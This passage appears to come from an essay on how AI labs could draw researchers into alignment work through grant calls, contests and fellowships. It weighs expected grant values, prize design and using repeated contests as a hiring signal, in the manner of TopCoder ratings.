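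A funded call should attract more applicants, mostly people already working in or near the field. The largest Superalignment grants were $2 million, half of what Myers thought a biomedical scientist would need to change topic by 30%. If 7.5% of applicants win, as in the later Alignment Project, a $2 million grant has an expected value of $150,000 per applicant. More work from people in or near the field may be what a lab wants, especially if experienced people do the work better. But if it wants to bring in new people, it would probably get more for its money by paying students and recent graduates, as fellowships do.

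A contest should attract many weak entries and a few very good ones. If the problem is open-ended and entrants try different approaches, the best entry should get better as more people enter. The farm shows and TopCoder both suggest that a lab doesn't need a large cash prize if it offers recognition that people value. Recognising several kinds of achievement could also attract more people than making one prize larger.

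A single contest on an uncertain problem would be a noisy hiring test because the winner may have chosen a good approach by luck. TopCoder deals with this by rating its members on their results over many contests. A lab that ran a series of contests on different problems could do the same and invite the people who repeatedly did well, even if they never won.
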